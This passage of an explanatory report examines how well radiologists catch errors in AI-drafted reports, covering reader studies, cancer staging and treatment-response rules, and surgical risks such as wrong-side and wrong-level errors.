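Reports averaged 0.27 such errors with drafts and 0.38 with the template, and the median reporting time fell from 573 seconds to 435 with drafts. But the error averages amount to about eight errors in 30 reports with drafts and eleven in 29 with the template. If the errors were independent, the data would be compatible with anything from a 70% reduction in errors with drafts to a 75% increase.

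Acosta and colleagues don't report what share of the planted errors their readers removed, which is the number a hospital would most want to know. Their software also highlighted every abnormal finding in the draft, true or not, which would help a reader notice an invented finding but not a missing one. Four of the seven authors work part-time for a radiology AI company.

In the *RadMatch* annotation exercise, radiologists' only task was to find errors. They logged 1.3 errors per reading in reports with one or two planted errors, 2.7 in reports with three or four, and 4.2 in reports with five to seven. Using the midpoint of each range, they logged about 87%, 77% and 70% as many errors as were planted, although some of the logged errors may not have been the planted ones. They rarely raised false alarms, logging only three errors in 32 readings of reports without planted errors. They had a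 reference report for comparison and no patients waiting, so their results are probably close to the best a hospital could hope for.

The three reviewers in the MAIRA-X study did much worse. They agreed so rarely on what counted as an error that the average reviewer flagged less than half of the errors Sharma and colleagues collected from all three. At sign-off, too, only one radiologist judges the draft.

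There is little direct evidence on how often radiologists catch omissions in drafts. The closest comparison is a study outside radiology, in which Biro and colleagues (2025) planted errors in AI-drafted replies to patients' messages. The physicians who reviewed the replies caught omissions about as often as factual errors, according to *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026). But a physician can compare a reply with the patient's message, which is usually short, while a radiologist may have to find the missing item in hundreds of images.

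A second AI would not solve this problem. Fox and colleagues gave language models the transcript of a consultation and two versions of the clinical note, one of them flawed. The models scored the flawed note lower 79% to 94% of the time if it contained added or altered content, but only 50% to 63% if something was missing; random guessing would achieve 50%. Making the model list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note helped, but the better version of this method still detected only 36.9% of the notes with omissions.

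Readers can also make a good draft worse. Khoobi, von der Stueck and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of Reporting Mode and Clinical Experience on Radiologists' Gaze*, had six residents and two medical students report 35 intensive care chest X-rays in three ways. They told the readers that the AI could make mistakes and measured the readers' agreement with a panel of six experts, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

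| How the report was made | Agreement with experts | Seconds per X-ray |
|---|---|---|
| Free text | 0.58 | 88 |
| Empty template | 0.60 | 37 |
| Template filled in by AI | 0.71 | 25 |
| AI alone | 0.81 | – |

The AI's answers helped the readers, but on balance the readers' edits moved the reports further from the experts' view. The AI had an advantage because it was trained on X-rays and reports from the same hospital and may have picked up local grading habits. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that every edit is a correction.

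Eye tracking in the same study gave mixed evidence about how carefully the readers looked. The number of quick eye movements across the X-ray fell from 205 with free text to 123 with the empty template and 97 with the AI-filled one, but the difference between the two templates was not statistically significant.

### Checking an AI's opinion and a colleague's

Radiologists can be more critical of an AI than of each other. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026) used mammograms from 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. Either a commercial AI or one of five radiologists first marked the suspicious areas, and the marks looked the same either way. Four other radiologists then reviewed every case and could accept, dismiss or add marks. The researchers randomised whether the first reader was the AI or a radiologist, and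 whether the second reader knew which it was.

The second readers had about twice the odds of overturning a wrong opinion if it came from the AI. They corrected an error in 19.1% of cases when they knew who had read first, compared with 13.6% when they didn't. These results are the opposite of what Dratsch's experiment might suggest. One possible reason is that these readers had seen a summary of the AI's performance and common failures, and were reviewing someone else's marks.

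Yet the final decisions were less accurate when the AI went first (80.8% against 85.0%). The AI raised more false alarms than the radiologists did. Most of the second readers' extra scrutiny went to these false alarms, and they removed many but left too many in place. They also found fewer of the cancers, 85.2% compared with 90.7% after a human first reader.

How often they corrected a false alarm depended on what it looked like. They dismissed 63% of the large benign calcifications that the AI had marked, but only 21% of the benign masses, which are easier to mistake for cancer. The study's counts, which combine AI and human first readers, also show how often a second look helped or harmed:

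| First opinion | Number | What the second reader did |
|---|---|---|
| Missed cancer | 52 | Found it in 20 (38%) |
| False alarm | 394 | Removed it in 193 (49%) |
| Correctly marked cancer | 316 | Dismissed it in 13 (4%) |
| Correct all-clear | 998 | Raised a false alarm in 55 (6%) |

These readers were looking for mistakes in a set where more than a fifth of the breasts contained cancer, yet they failed to detect 62% of the cancers the AI had missed. Staying alert may be harder in ordinary screening, where fewer than one woman in a hundred has cancer. The study used marks on images, and readers may respond differently to a paragraph of confident text. At least one author is affiliated with Hera-MI, the company that makes the AI.

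### Drafts in everyday use

With catch rates like these, one might expect drafts to make signed reports worse. The studies of drafts in clinical use haven't found that.

At Northwestern, Huang and colleagues studied AI-drafted X-ray reports in a 12-hospital system between November 2023 and April 2024. A limited group of radiologists could choose to start from the draft, and cases were not assigned at random. The researchers compared 11,980 readings done with the software to an equal number that the same radiologists had done just before they first used it, matching the two sets for the proportion of chest X-rays. Mean documentation time fell 15.5%, from 189.2 seconds to 159.8, but did not change in a control group of radiologists without drafts.

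Other radiologists reviewed 400 reports from each set, without knowing which had started as drafts, and found no change in accuracy. The radiologists who used the drafts had edited them heavily, changing a median of about 31 words per 100 in chest X-ray drafts and 63 per 100 in other X-ray drafts. Some of these edits must have been stylistic, but the radiologists don't appear to have accepted the drafts blindly.

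The study was too small to rule out a modest rise in serious errors. If 4% of reports written without drafts contained a serious error, comparing 400 of them with 400 written from drafts would usually fail to detect a rise to 6%. The researchers also counted addenda, the corrections that radiologists add after signing, and found 17 with drafts and 16 without. But a radiologist writes an addendum only if somebody notices the mistake. The radiologists may also have chosen drafts for the easier cases, which would make both the time saved and the quality look better than they were.

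In November 2026, Aidoc announced better results for its investigational product First Read. Specialist radiologists reviewed more than 20,000 CT and chest X-ray reports without knowing which ones had involved First Read. On CT, they found clinically significant discrepancies in 2.4% of reports with First Read and 4.4% without it, according to Imaging Technology News' *New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI* (2026). The figures for chest X-rays were 3.3% and 4.8%.

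Aidoc presents this as a preliminary blinded peer review, not a randomised trial. Blinding stops reviewers from favouring one group, but the groups themselves may differ. If the First Read group had stronger radiologists or easier scans, its discrepancy rate would be lower even if the drafts made no difference. The result is promising, and a trial that randomised scans to be read with or without a draft could establish whether the drafts reduce discrepancies.

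The Swedish MASAI trial tested AI that supports the reading of breast screening images, not AI that drafts reports. It randomised more than 105,000 women to AI-supported or standard double reading. Sánchez reports that radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it, while their reading workload fell by 44%. Cancers found between screening rounds were no more common in the AI group. So AI can improve the average result even though readers sometimes accept its mistakes.

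Over about 17 months of daily work at the American hospital group Northwell, radiologists and an AI program that looks for clots in the lung disagreed on about 2% of CT scans. The AI was right in 23% of the disagreements, according to AuntMinnie's *Clinical utility study confirms need for strong AI oversight*, so radiologists who overruled it were right about three times in four. This count leaves out any wrong AI results that the radiologists accepted.

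### From draft errors to signed errors

Whether drafts help or harm overall depends on three numbers. Let e be the share of drafts that contain a significant error, and c the share of those errors that the radiologist catches. Let r be the share of correct drafts that the radiologist turns into a wrong report. The signed error rate is then:

e(1 − c) + (1 − e)r

The first part counts draft errors that remain in the final report, and the second counts errors the radiologist introduces. The table uses illustrative values, not measurements, with e at 5%, r at 1.5%, and c varying. For comparison, the radiologists' error rate without drafts is 4.4%, the same as the unaided CT discrepancy rate in the First Read study.

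| Draft errors caught (c) | Surviving draft errors per 1,000 reports | Errors introduced per 1,000 reports | Signed error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10 | 14 | 2.4% |
| 60% | 20 | 14 | 3.4% |
| 40% | 30 | 14 | 4.4% |
| 30% | 35 | 14 | 4.9% |

On these assumptions, drafts make reports safer if radiologists catch more than about 40% of the errors, and less safe otherwise. Catch rates in the reader experiments were both above and below that threshold. The second readers in the study by Sossavi and colleagues found 38% of missed cancers, while the annotators in *RadMatch* logged at least 70% as many errors as were planted.

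The value of r matters just as much. Setting it at 1.5% assumes that a correct draft prevents most of the errors a radiologist would make alone. If correct drafts gave no help, r would be 4.4%, and the signed error rate would be 6.2% even if radiologists caught 60% of draft errors.

The three numbers also affect one another. Suppose a developer halves the draft error rate to 2.5%, and radiologists, who now see fewer errors, check less carefully and catch only 20% of them instead of 60%. Radiologists would still miss 20 draft errors per 1,000 reports, and the error rate in signed reports would barely change. Nobody has shown that radiologists would become that much less careful, but Park's results suggest that they would become somewhat less careful.

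Doctors may also lose skill when they use AI routinely. In a colonoscopy study that Sánchez reviews, doctors' rate of finding precancerous growths without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after AI became routine. The study was a single before-and-after comparison, so other changes could explain the drop. Teaching doctors about AI doesn't seem to be enough to prevent errors either. In another trial in that review, wrong advice still misled physicians trained in AI literacy.

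### Fewer errors overall, but more of the dangerous ones

Dratsch's experiment and the First Read results can both be right, because Dratsch measured accuracy in the cases where the AI was wrong, while Aidoc averaged over all cases. Suppose Dratsch's very experienced radiologists had received wrong suggestions in only 5% of cases. They would have graded 80.5% of all mammograms correctly, compared with 82.3% if every suggestion had been right. The average would fall by less than two percentage points, even though accuracy almost halved for women whose mammograms came with a wrong suggestion.

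Averages can hide differences between readers too. In older research, Povyakalo and colleagues found that software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms raised sensitivity by 0.016 for the readers who were worst at telling cancers from normal images. It lowered sensitivity by 0.145 for the six best readers, according to *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026). A hospital may well rely on its best readers for the hardest cases.

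The same can happen with a rare finding. In a hypothetical set of 10,000 scans, 100 show a rare and dangerous finding, such as free air from a perforated bowel. Radiologists working alone miss it in 10 of the 100. The drafts omit it in 40, and radiologists catch 60% of those omissions, which leaves 16 missed. They also wrongly remove the finding from 3 of the 60 correct drafts. For the other scans, the table uses the First Read rates for CT.

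| Illustrative example | Scans | Errors without drafts | Errors with drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scans with the dangerous finding | 100 | 10 | 19 |
| All other scans | 9,900 | 436 | 238 |
| Total | 10,000 | 446 | 257 |

Total errors fall by 42%, while missed cases of the dangerous finding almost double. Even a peer review of 20,000 reports, half of them with AI drafts, would include only about 100 patients with the finding in each group, so the difference between 10 misses and 19 could be due to chance.

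## What needs checking when a report sets a cancer's stage?

A cancer's stage describes how far it has grown and spread. Doctors often use the stage to decide whether to try to cure the cancer with surgery or control it with drugs. They work out much of the stage from radiology reports, so one wrong sentence in an AI draft can change the treatment plan.

### How imaging sets the stage

Doctors stage most solid tumours with the TNM system. T describes the size and local extent of the original tumour, N whether the cancer has reached nearby lymph nodes, and M whether it has spread (metastasized) to distant parts of the body. Together, these give a stage from I to IV. The rules differ by type of cancer and change over time. *Implementation of the 9th TNM for lung cancer* (Argentieri, Valsecchi and colleagues, 2025) explains the edition that took effect for lung cancer in January 2025.

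For a lung tumour, T depends partly on the largest diameter of its solid part, which the radiologist measures on thin CT slices. A tumour of up to 3 cm is T1, with a subcategory for each centimetre, and one between 3 and 4 cm is T2a. Invasion can matter more than size, because even a small tumour is T4 if it has grown into the heart or a great vessel.

Spread to lymph nodes (N) is harder to judge from a scan. *Clinical TNM Lung Cancer Staging* (2025) counts a node as abnormal on CT if its short axis exceeds 1 cm, but inflamed nodes also swell and small ones can contain cancer. In pooled results cited by Argentieri and colleagues, CT had a sensitivity of 61% and a specificity of 79% for nodal spread, compared with 85% and 90% for PET/CT, which also shows where the body takes up a radioactive sugar. Argentieri and colleagues advise confirming suspicious nodes by biopsy where possible, especially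 when the aim is cure.

The number of affected node groups, called stations, now matters too. If a T1 tumour has spread to one station in the middle of the chest on its own side (N2a), the cancer is stage IIB; if it has spread to two or more (N2b), it is stage IIIA. Surgeons may find it easier to remove all of the cancer when only one station is involved, according to *Contemporary Lung Cancer Nodal Staging and Therapeutic Decision-Making* (2026). A draft that mentions "enlarged mediastinal nodes" without naming the stations leaves out information the surgeon needs.

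Setting the M category requires searching everything the scan covers for metastases. Spread to the other lung is M1a, a single metastasis outside the chest is M1b, and several are M1c.

Suppose a man has a 2.8 cm solid tumour in his right lung, no abnormal nodes, and a 2 cm nodule in his left adrenal gland. Lung cancer often spreads to the adrenal glands, but harmless growths called adenomas are common there as well. His treatment depends on one sentence:

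| What the report states about the adrenal glands | TNM | Stage | Likely next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, or "normal" | T1c N0 M0 | IA | Surgery with the aim of cure |
| "Left adrenal adenoma" | T1c N0 M0 | IA | Surgery with the aim of cure |
| "Left adrenal nodule, possible metastasis" | M undecided | Undecided | More imaging or a biopsy |
| "Left adrenal metastasis" | T1c N0 M1b | IVA | Mainly drug treatment |

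If the nodule is a metastasis and the draft omits it, a surgeon may remove part of the patient's lung and leave cancer in his adrenal gland. Doctors sometimes treat a single metastasis locally as well as giving drugs, but they can only consider that if they know the metastasis is there. If the nodule is an adenoma and the draft calls it a metastasis, the patient may lose his chance of a cure.

Heimer, Dexl and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence for TNM staging in NSCLC*, tested a program that outlines suspected tumours on PET/CT scans of patients with the most common type of lung cancer. The program made both mistakes, missing three adrenal metastases and marking four adenomas as cancer.

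### When one millimetre can end a treatment

Once treatment starts, doctors use repeat scans to see whether it is working. Clinical trials usually measure this with a set of rules called RECIST 1.1. The reader chooses up to five target lesions, with no more than two in any organ, and adds up their diameters. According to EORTC's *RECIST 1.1 guidelines for solid tumors*, the disease has progressed if the sum rises by at least 20% and at least 5 mm from its smallest earlier value. A new lesion also counts as progression. In the examples below, the smallest earlier sum is also the first one:

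| Smallest earlier sum | New sum | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 mm | 59 mm | +9 mm (18%) | Stable |
| 50 mm | 60 mm | +10 mm (20%) | Progression |
| 20 mm | 24 mm | +4 mm (20%) | Stable |
| 20 mm | 25 mm | +5 mm (25%) | Progression |

A patient in a trial often has to stop the drug when the disease progresses, so a measurement of 60 mm instead of 59 mm can end a treatment that was still helping. Oncologists have more freedom outside trials, but a report of progression is still a strong reason to change drugs.

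Ordinary measuring error is large enough to matter. *Assessing the reliability of Response Evaluation Criteria In Solid Tumors (RECIST)* (Smesseim, Bucho and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 88 studies. In one, patients with lung cancer had two CT scans within 15 minutes. No tumour could have grown noticeably in that time, yet 3% of the measured changes reached the 20% threshold.

The choice of target lesions seems to matter even more than how they are measured. In another study in the review, readers agreed on the patient's response to treatment in 19 of 25 cases when they chose the same lesions, but in only 3 of 16 when they chose different ones.

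Software can make the measurements more consistent. Of 19 studies in the review that compared manual with semi-automatic measurement, 18 found more variation between readers with the manual method. In *Fully Automated AI-Based Lymph Node Measurements in Chest CT* (2026), 13 radiologists' measurements of the same 60 nodes differed significantly, while the AI's results agreed well with the radiologists' median. The nodes came from only seven patients.

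Systems that write text may measure less accurately. *FZ-VLM* (2026) describes a model that drafts descriptions of lung nodules and recommends follow-up. Its diameter measurements were off by an average of 2.58 mm, which was better than the study's human baseline. If tumour sizes were spread evenly, an average error that large would put about a quarter of tumours in the wrong 1 cm band.

There is little evidence on AI that carries out the whole RECIST assessment from images. *Artificial Intelligence for RECIST-Based Radiologic Treatment Response Assessment in Solid Tumors* (2026), a systematic review, reports results from only two image-based studies. In one of these, the software was given preselected target lesions, so it didn't have to choose them, which is the step where human readers seem to differ most.

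A report can also misclassify a patient's response when every measurement is right. Suppose the patient's sums on four successive scans are 100, 50, 58 and 62 mm. RECIST compares the last sum with the smallest, 50 mm, and the 24% rise counts as progression. A comparison with the previous scan would show a rise of only 7%, and a comparison with the first would show a 38% fall, so both would miss the progression. A drafting system that receives only the most recent earlier scan can't apply the RECIST rule. SWOG, a cancer trials network, advises its investigators not to rely on the dictated radiology report alone and to have the same person measure each time.

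### Misreading the scan and misapplying the rules

A stage can be wrong because someone misread the scan or misapplied the staging rules. Different people often do these two jobs. Radiology reports describe the tumour but rarely state its TNM stage, according to *Augmenting Large Language Model With Prompt Engineering and Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), so the treating doctor has to apply the rules.

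Heimer and colleagues mainly measured errors in reading scans. Their program outlined suspected tumours in 306 patients, and two imaging experts then determined the stage from the outlines. The program in *Automatic metabolic breast cancer staging* (2026) assigned the TNM categories itself from PET/CT scans.

Other researchers gave language models reports that radiologists had already written, which tests how well the models interpret text and apply rules:

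- Xu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for automated TNM staging from PET-CT reports*, used 552 reports covering six types of cancer.
- Yeh, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Large language model ensemble for automated TNM staging from radiology reports*, used 81 test reports on nine lung cancer cases.
- Ai, Kwok and colleagues (2026), in *Commercial large language models for oral cavity cancer staging*, used 104 MRI reports and asked for T, N and the overall stage.

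| Who or what assigned the category | Starting from | T correct | N correct | M correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts using AI outlines, lung | Images | 78% | 87% | 68% |
| AI program, breast | Images | 62% | 74% | 82% |
| ChatGPT 5, six cancers | Reports | 84% | 79% | 76% |
| Junior radiologists, six cancers | Reports | 78% | 72% | 68% |
| GPT-4o with voting, lung | Reports | 70% | 91% | 89% |
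| ChatGPT 5.4, mouth | Reports | 76% | 88% | – |
| DeepSeek V3.2, mouth | Reports | 55% | 63% | – |
| Oral surgeon, mouth | Reports | 77% | 77% | – |
| Oncologist, mouth | Reports | 74% | 78% | – |

The rows come from different cancers and different mixes of patients, so small gaps between studies mean little.

The lung program in the first row found 95.8% of tumour deposits, but only 207 of the 306 patients (68%) ended up with the right stage, because one false spot anywhere in the body can turn M0 into M1. Worn joints and healing rib fractures were among the most common causes of false spots. The stage was too high for 88 patients and too low for 11. In the worst cases, 16 early cancers were staged as IV and one stage IV cancer was staged as early.

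Language models also make many mistakes when a radiologist has already read the scan. ChatGPT 5 gave the wrong M category for 24% of reports, although five junior radiologists voting together did worse, at 32%. Xu and colleagues excluded reports with incomplete information or uncertain staging, so everyday reports would probably be harder. But the models are improving quickly. ChatGPT 3.5 got the M category wrong for 47% of the same reports.

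Average accuracy again hides poor results in rare categories. In the study by Yeh and colleagues, the best system got M right in 89% of reports overall, but in only four of the ten reports with spread to the other lung and neither of the two reports with a single metastasis outside the chest. The man with the adrenal metastasis would belong to this last group.

Ordinary software could catch some of the rule errors. DeepSeek assigned one patient to N3c, a category that doesn't exist, and checking against a list of valid categories would catch that. Software can also check whether the stated T, N and M give the stated stage, but not whether the tumour has grown into an artery.

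Reports can also omit details needed for staging. Ai and colleagues excluded 98 of 202 reports, most because they didn't state how deeply the tumour had grown, which the staging rules have required since 2017. Fujisawa, Kurokawa and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model-Based Automated Tumor, Node, Metastasis Staging and Resectability Assessment*, had a language model look for missing details in pancreatic cancer reports. A warning about these would be useful while the radiologist still has the images open.

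Some disagreements about stage arise because readers interpret uncertain wording differently. Yeh and colleagues describe a report of a 47 mm lung mass with "possible invasion into the left pulmonary artery" and a small nodule in the other lung that was "possibly inflammatory or metastasis". Two experienced clinicians counted both the possible invasion and the possible metastasis, and chose T4 and M1a, which is stage IV. The radiologists who labelled the dataset counted neither and chose T2b and M0, which is stage II if the nodes are clear. Small changes in how a draft expresses doubt could therefore change a patient's stage.

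### How often specialists change the stage

Hospitals have long asked specialists to reread cancer scans from elsewhere, and the results give some idea of how often human readers get staging wrong without AI drafts. In *Clinical impact of routine second‑opinion reading*, Lijnen, Vierling and colleagues (2026) studied 600 Dutch patients with invasive bladder cancer whose PET/CT scans all had a second reading. The second reading led to a clinically important change in stage for 5.5% of patients and a change in recommended treatment for 3.7%.

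In one of these patients, the first reader had attributed a bright spot on a rib to an old injury. The second reader suspected a metastasis, and the plan changed from treatment aimed at cure to drugs alone. Later follow-up supported the second reader. Most of the disagreements (26 of 33) were about lymph nodes. Later evidence was available for 25 patients and supported the second reader in 20 of them.

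Older studies found much higher rates. In *Impact of neuroradiologist second opinion on staging and management* (2013), rereading changed the stage in 56% of head and neck cancer cases and the treatment in 38% of patients. According to *Added value of double reading in diagnostic radiology* (2018), specialists who reread prostate MRI scans disagreed with 30% of first reports about whether the cancer had grown through the prostate's outer layer. For breast imaging from other hospitals, *Repeat Breast Ultrasound Demonstrates Utility with Added Cancer Detection* cites a 16% disagreement rate and a change in treatment for 7%.

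Lijnen and colleagues suggest two reasons for the gap. Many earlier studies covered only scans sent for a second opinion, which tend to be difficult, and scanners and readers have since improved. At the larger of their two centres, the disagreement rate fell from 8.4% in 2015–2020 to 3.3% in 2021–2024. However, their second readers could see the first report, which may have led them to accept some of its mistakes.

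Having a specialist reread every staging scan would therefore be expensive for the number of plans it changed, at least where the first readers are good. Lijnen and colleagues suggest focusing second readings on patients with suspected nodal disease. Among those without distant spread, the second reading changed the stage for 10%. Nobody knows yet whether AI drafts would raise or lower these rates.

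### Does the tumour board catch the error?

Many cancer patients' cases go to a tumour board, a meeting where surgeons, oncologists, radiologists and other specialists plan treatment. The board can be a safeguard. *Impact of neuroradiologist second opinion on staging and management* cites a head and neck study by Wheless and colleagues in which board review changed the diagnosis, stage or treatment plan for 27% of patients.

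Boards are probably much better at catching false metastases than missed ones. If a report describes an adrenal metastasis in a patient who could otherwise have surgery, somebody is likely to ask for a biopsy. Heimer and colleagues expect such reviews to clear up most of their program's false alarms before treatment begins. But if the report doesn't mention the adrenal gland, nobody at the meeting has a reason to ask about it. The board will catch the omission only if a radiologist searches the whole scan again, rather than just showing the images the report describes.

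A board that works from the text can't reliably catch mistakes in applying the rules either. The surgeon and oncologist in the study by Ai and colleagues had 18 and 13 years of experience, but they assigned the wrong overall stage to about three patients in ten when working from the reports alone. They also worked separately, so a full board with the images would probably do better.

Adding another AI could make an error look better supported than it is. *AI-MDT* (2026) describes a platform that imitates a tumour board for lung cancer. It takes T from the CT images but M from the text of radiology reports. If a draft missed the adrenal metastasis and a radiologist signed it, the platform would probably report that the cancer hadn't spread. The human tumour board would then have two documents that agree because one repeats the other's omission.

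Scans taken during treatment may never reach a tumor board, because the oncologist often acts directly on the report. For a first staging scan, a hospital should count the board as a second check only if a radiologist has examined the images, not just the AI draft, before the meeting.

### The statements to verify against the images

Heimer and colleagues recommend mandatory expert oversight of the AI's M category and of any case with multiple lesions. The evidence on nodes, measurements and wording supports a somewhat longer list:

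| Statement in the draft | What the radiologist should do |
|---|---|
| Tumour size close to a cut-off | Measure the part of the tumour that the staging rules specify again |
| Invasion of a nearby structure, or its absence | Look at the boundary in more than one plane and choose the wording of any doubt personally |
| Affected lymph nodes | Check and name each station, and mark which nodes need a biopsy |
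| "No distant metastasis", or no mention of one | Search the other lung, liver, adrenal glands and bones before relying on the draft, and state which areas the scan didn't cover |
| A single distant metastasis | Look for a harmless explanation, compare earlier scans and state whether a biopsy is needed |
| "Stable", "response" or "progression" | Confirm that the target lesions are the same, find the smallest earlier sum, repeat the calculation and look for new lesions |
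| The TNM category or stage | Check which edition of the rules the draft used and whether the findings support each letter |

The fourth row needs the most time to check because there is no finding to click on. An area the scan didn't cover can also be mistaken for one free of disease. Four of the metastases that Heimer and colleagues' program missed were in the brain, and they attribute missed brain metastases partly to staging without a brain MRI.

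Radiologists can spend less time checking for errors that wouldn't change the treatment. A patient with confirmed metastases in the liver and bones is already stage IVB, and another bone metastasis won't change the stage, although it may still need treatment if it threatens the spine. But if a patient is about to have a lung tumour removed, a single missed metastasis could make the operation the wrong treatment.

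## What needs checking when a report sends a patient to surgery?

Doctors can sometimes correct a wrong cancer stage before treatment has done much harm, but they can't undo an operation. Surgical patients have an extra protection, because a surgeon examines them and may look at the scan before operating. This mostly helps patients who were referred for an operation they don't need. If a draft omits the finding that should have led to a referral, the patient isn't sent to a surgeon who could notice the omission.

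### Unnecessary operations and missed ones

Suppose 2% of patients who get a certain scan have a condition that needs surgery, and AI drafts report the condition with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity. Of 1,000 patients, 20 have the condition, and the drafts report it in 18 of them. The drafts also report it in 49 of the 980 patients who don't have it, so only 18 of the 67 positive drafts (27%) are correct.

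Now suppose a radiologist checks those 67 drafts against the images, keeps 90% of the true findings and removes 90% of the false ones:

| Per 1,000 patients | AI drafts alone | After a check of the positive drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Condition correctly reported | 18 | 16 |
| False alarms | 49 | 5 |
| Condition missed | 2 | 4 |
| Share of positive reports that are right | 27% | 77% |

The check removes most of the unnecessary referrals, but it also leads to two more missed cases. It can't catch the two that the drafts missed, because they are among the 933 negative drafts. The 90% is optimistic, since second readers removed only about half of the false alarms in the breast screening experiment by Sossavi and colleagues.

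Whether a hospital should spend its time on the 67 positive drafts or the 933 negative ones depends on which mistake is worse. Let p be the probability that the finding is real, H the harm of an unnecessary operation and M the harm of missing a necessary one. Operating is the better choice when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × H, which means when

p > H / (H + M)

When a finding has a 27% chance of being real, operating straight away makes sense only if a missed case is at least 2.7 times as harmful as an unnecessary operation. That is plausible for a perforated bowel, but not for a tiny aneurysm that may never burst.

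### An emergency: suspected appendicitis

A positive draft is much more likely to be right when doctors already suspect the disease. If 40% of the patients scanned for suspected appendicitis have it, drafts with the same sensitivity and specificity would correctly report 360 cases per 1,000 patients and raise 30 false alarms, so about 92% of the positive drafts would be right. But 40 of the 610 negative drafts would miss appendicitis, so "normal appendix" is the finding that most needs checking in these patients.

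The surgeon on call usually does the second check, often at night and sometimes with only a preliminary report. The surgeon also examines the patient and sees the blood results. If the report describes a normal appendix but the patient's abdomen is rigid, the surgeon will probably phone the radiologist or go through the scan. A report that wrongly describes appendicitis is harder to catch, because the patient's abdominal pain is consistent with appendicitis. The surgeon may discover the mistake only on seeing a healthy appendix during the operation.

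The surgeon is also less likely to notice when a draft reports one finding correctly but omits another. In an older patient, such as the 58-year-old woman at the start of the report, a tumour in the first part of the large bowel can block the appendix and inflame it. If the draft mentions only the appendicitis, she may have the wrong operation. An abscess can also change the treatment, because surgeons often drain it and give antibiotics before they consider removing the appendix. A hard deposit inside the appendix makes treatment with antibiotics alone more likely to fail. The radiologist should look for all of these before signing a draft that reports appendicitis, even if the diagnosis is obvious.

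### A planned operation: an aneurysm close to the threshold

An abdominal aortic aneurysm is a bulge in the body's main artery. Surgeons commonly consider repairing one when it reaches 55 mm across in a man or 50 mm in a woman, and monitor smaller ones with repeat scans. As with tumours, a small measuring error can change the treatment.

Measuring the aorta at an angle is a common source of error. The aorta often bends, and a slice that cuts across it at an angle shows an oval instead of a circle. If the slice is tilted by 25 degrees, an aneurysm 50 mm across will appear 55 mm across at its widest (50 divided by the cosine of 25 degrees). An AI draft that uses the longest diameter on a standard slice could therefore send a man to a surgeon years too early.

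This overestimate would probably not lead to an operation. A surgeon who plans to place a stent graft, a fabric-covered tube that lines the artery, has to remeasure the aorta to choose the right size. But nobody does that for a man whose 56 mm aneurysm is reported as 51 mm. He goes back to routine monitoring, and his aneurysm may not be measured again for months. When a draft puts an aneurysm slightly below the threshold, radiologists should therefore remeasure it as carefully as they would one above the threshold.

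### Wrong side and wrong level

Radiologists mixed up left and right long before AI drafted reports. *Revealing the most common reporting errors through data mining* shows that "right" and "left" were among the words senior radiologists changed most often in residents' draft reports, whatever the type of scan.

Some of these mistakes remain in finished reports. In *Detecting Laterality Errors in Combined Radiographic Studies*, Weng, Chou and colleagues (2025) examined 10,000 X-ray reports from three hospital branches in Taiwan, all for orders in which the doctor had named a side. They found a side error in 120 reports (1.2%). The rate was 1.5% when one report covered several examinations and 0.6% when it covered only one. Not all of these errors would have harmed a patient, but Weng and colleagues cite cases in which surgeons operated on the wrong side and removed a patient's only working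 kidney or a healthy testicle.

The true error rate may be higher. The researchers compared the reports with the orders, not the images, and counted ambiguous cases as correct because only the images could settle them. Their method also works only when the order names a side, as an order for a left knee X-ray does. An order for an abdominal CT doesn't name one, so the method would miss the error if a draft consistently put a tumour in the wrong kidney.

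Software is good at finding errors that are visible in the text. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance*, found contradictions, left-right errors, wrong units and similar mistakes in 4.6% of 95,582 Chinese reports that senior radiologists had already reviewed as part of normal work. When three radiologists were then given 300 reports with errors, without the images, they found and correctly classified 45% to 67% of the errors, compared with 96% for a language model. Hospitals could reasonably leave this kind of proofreading to software and have radiologists spend the time on the images.

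The software still needs testing on ordinary reports. When Weng and colleagues tested GPT-4o on a balanced set of reports with inserted wrong-side errors, 98% of its alerts were right. On real reports from another branch, where errors were rare, 22% of its alerts were right. Combining the model with a set of anatomical rules raised the share of correct alerts to 70%, and the combination found 89% of the errors.

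Errors of spinal level are harder to find because a careful radiologist and a careful surgeon can still disagree about which level is which. Most people have five lumbar vertebrae above the sacrum, the fused bone at the base of the spine. In some people the lowest one looks partly like the sacrum, or the top of the sacrum looks like another lumbar vertebra. Estimates of how common these transitional vertebrae are range from 10% to 29%, according to *Preprocedural Imaging Review Before Performing Epidural Steroid Injections*. Andrade-Andrade and Acevedo-González (2026), in *Radiologic Insights*, warn that these vertebrae often go unnoticed.

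A radiologist may count a transitional vertebra as L5 and report a slipped disc at L4/5. A surgeon who counts the same vertebra as part of the sacrum will number every disc above it differently and may operate on the wrong one. *Imaging persistent spinal pain syndrome and spine surgery complications*, a guide for radiologists, describes this kind of miscommunication as a frequent cause of wrong-level surgery. Imaging after such an operation shows the slipped disc unchanged and the scar at another level.

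Rechecking the lumbar scan may not confirm which spinal level is affected. Some people have an extra or missing vertebra but normal-looking bones, which can be impossible to detect on an MRI of the lower back alone, according to *Incidence of numerical variants and transitional lumbosacral vertebrae on whole-spine MRI*. The reliable method is to count down from the top of the neck, which requires images of the whole spine. An AI system given only the lumbar scan has the same problem, but its draft may still name the level without expressing any doubt. If the anatomy is unusual, the radiologist should state how they numbered the vertebrae and mark the affected disc on an image that the surgeon can open.

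### What surgeons and theatre checklists can catch

A surgeon's examination is a good check on the reported side and level when the patient has symptoms. If the report describes a disc pressing on a right-sided nerve but the patient's left foot is weak, the surgeon has a strong reason to open the images. But a small kidney tumour usually causes no symptoms, so neither the patient nor the examination can show which side it is on.

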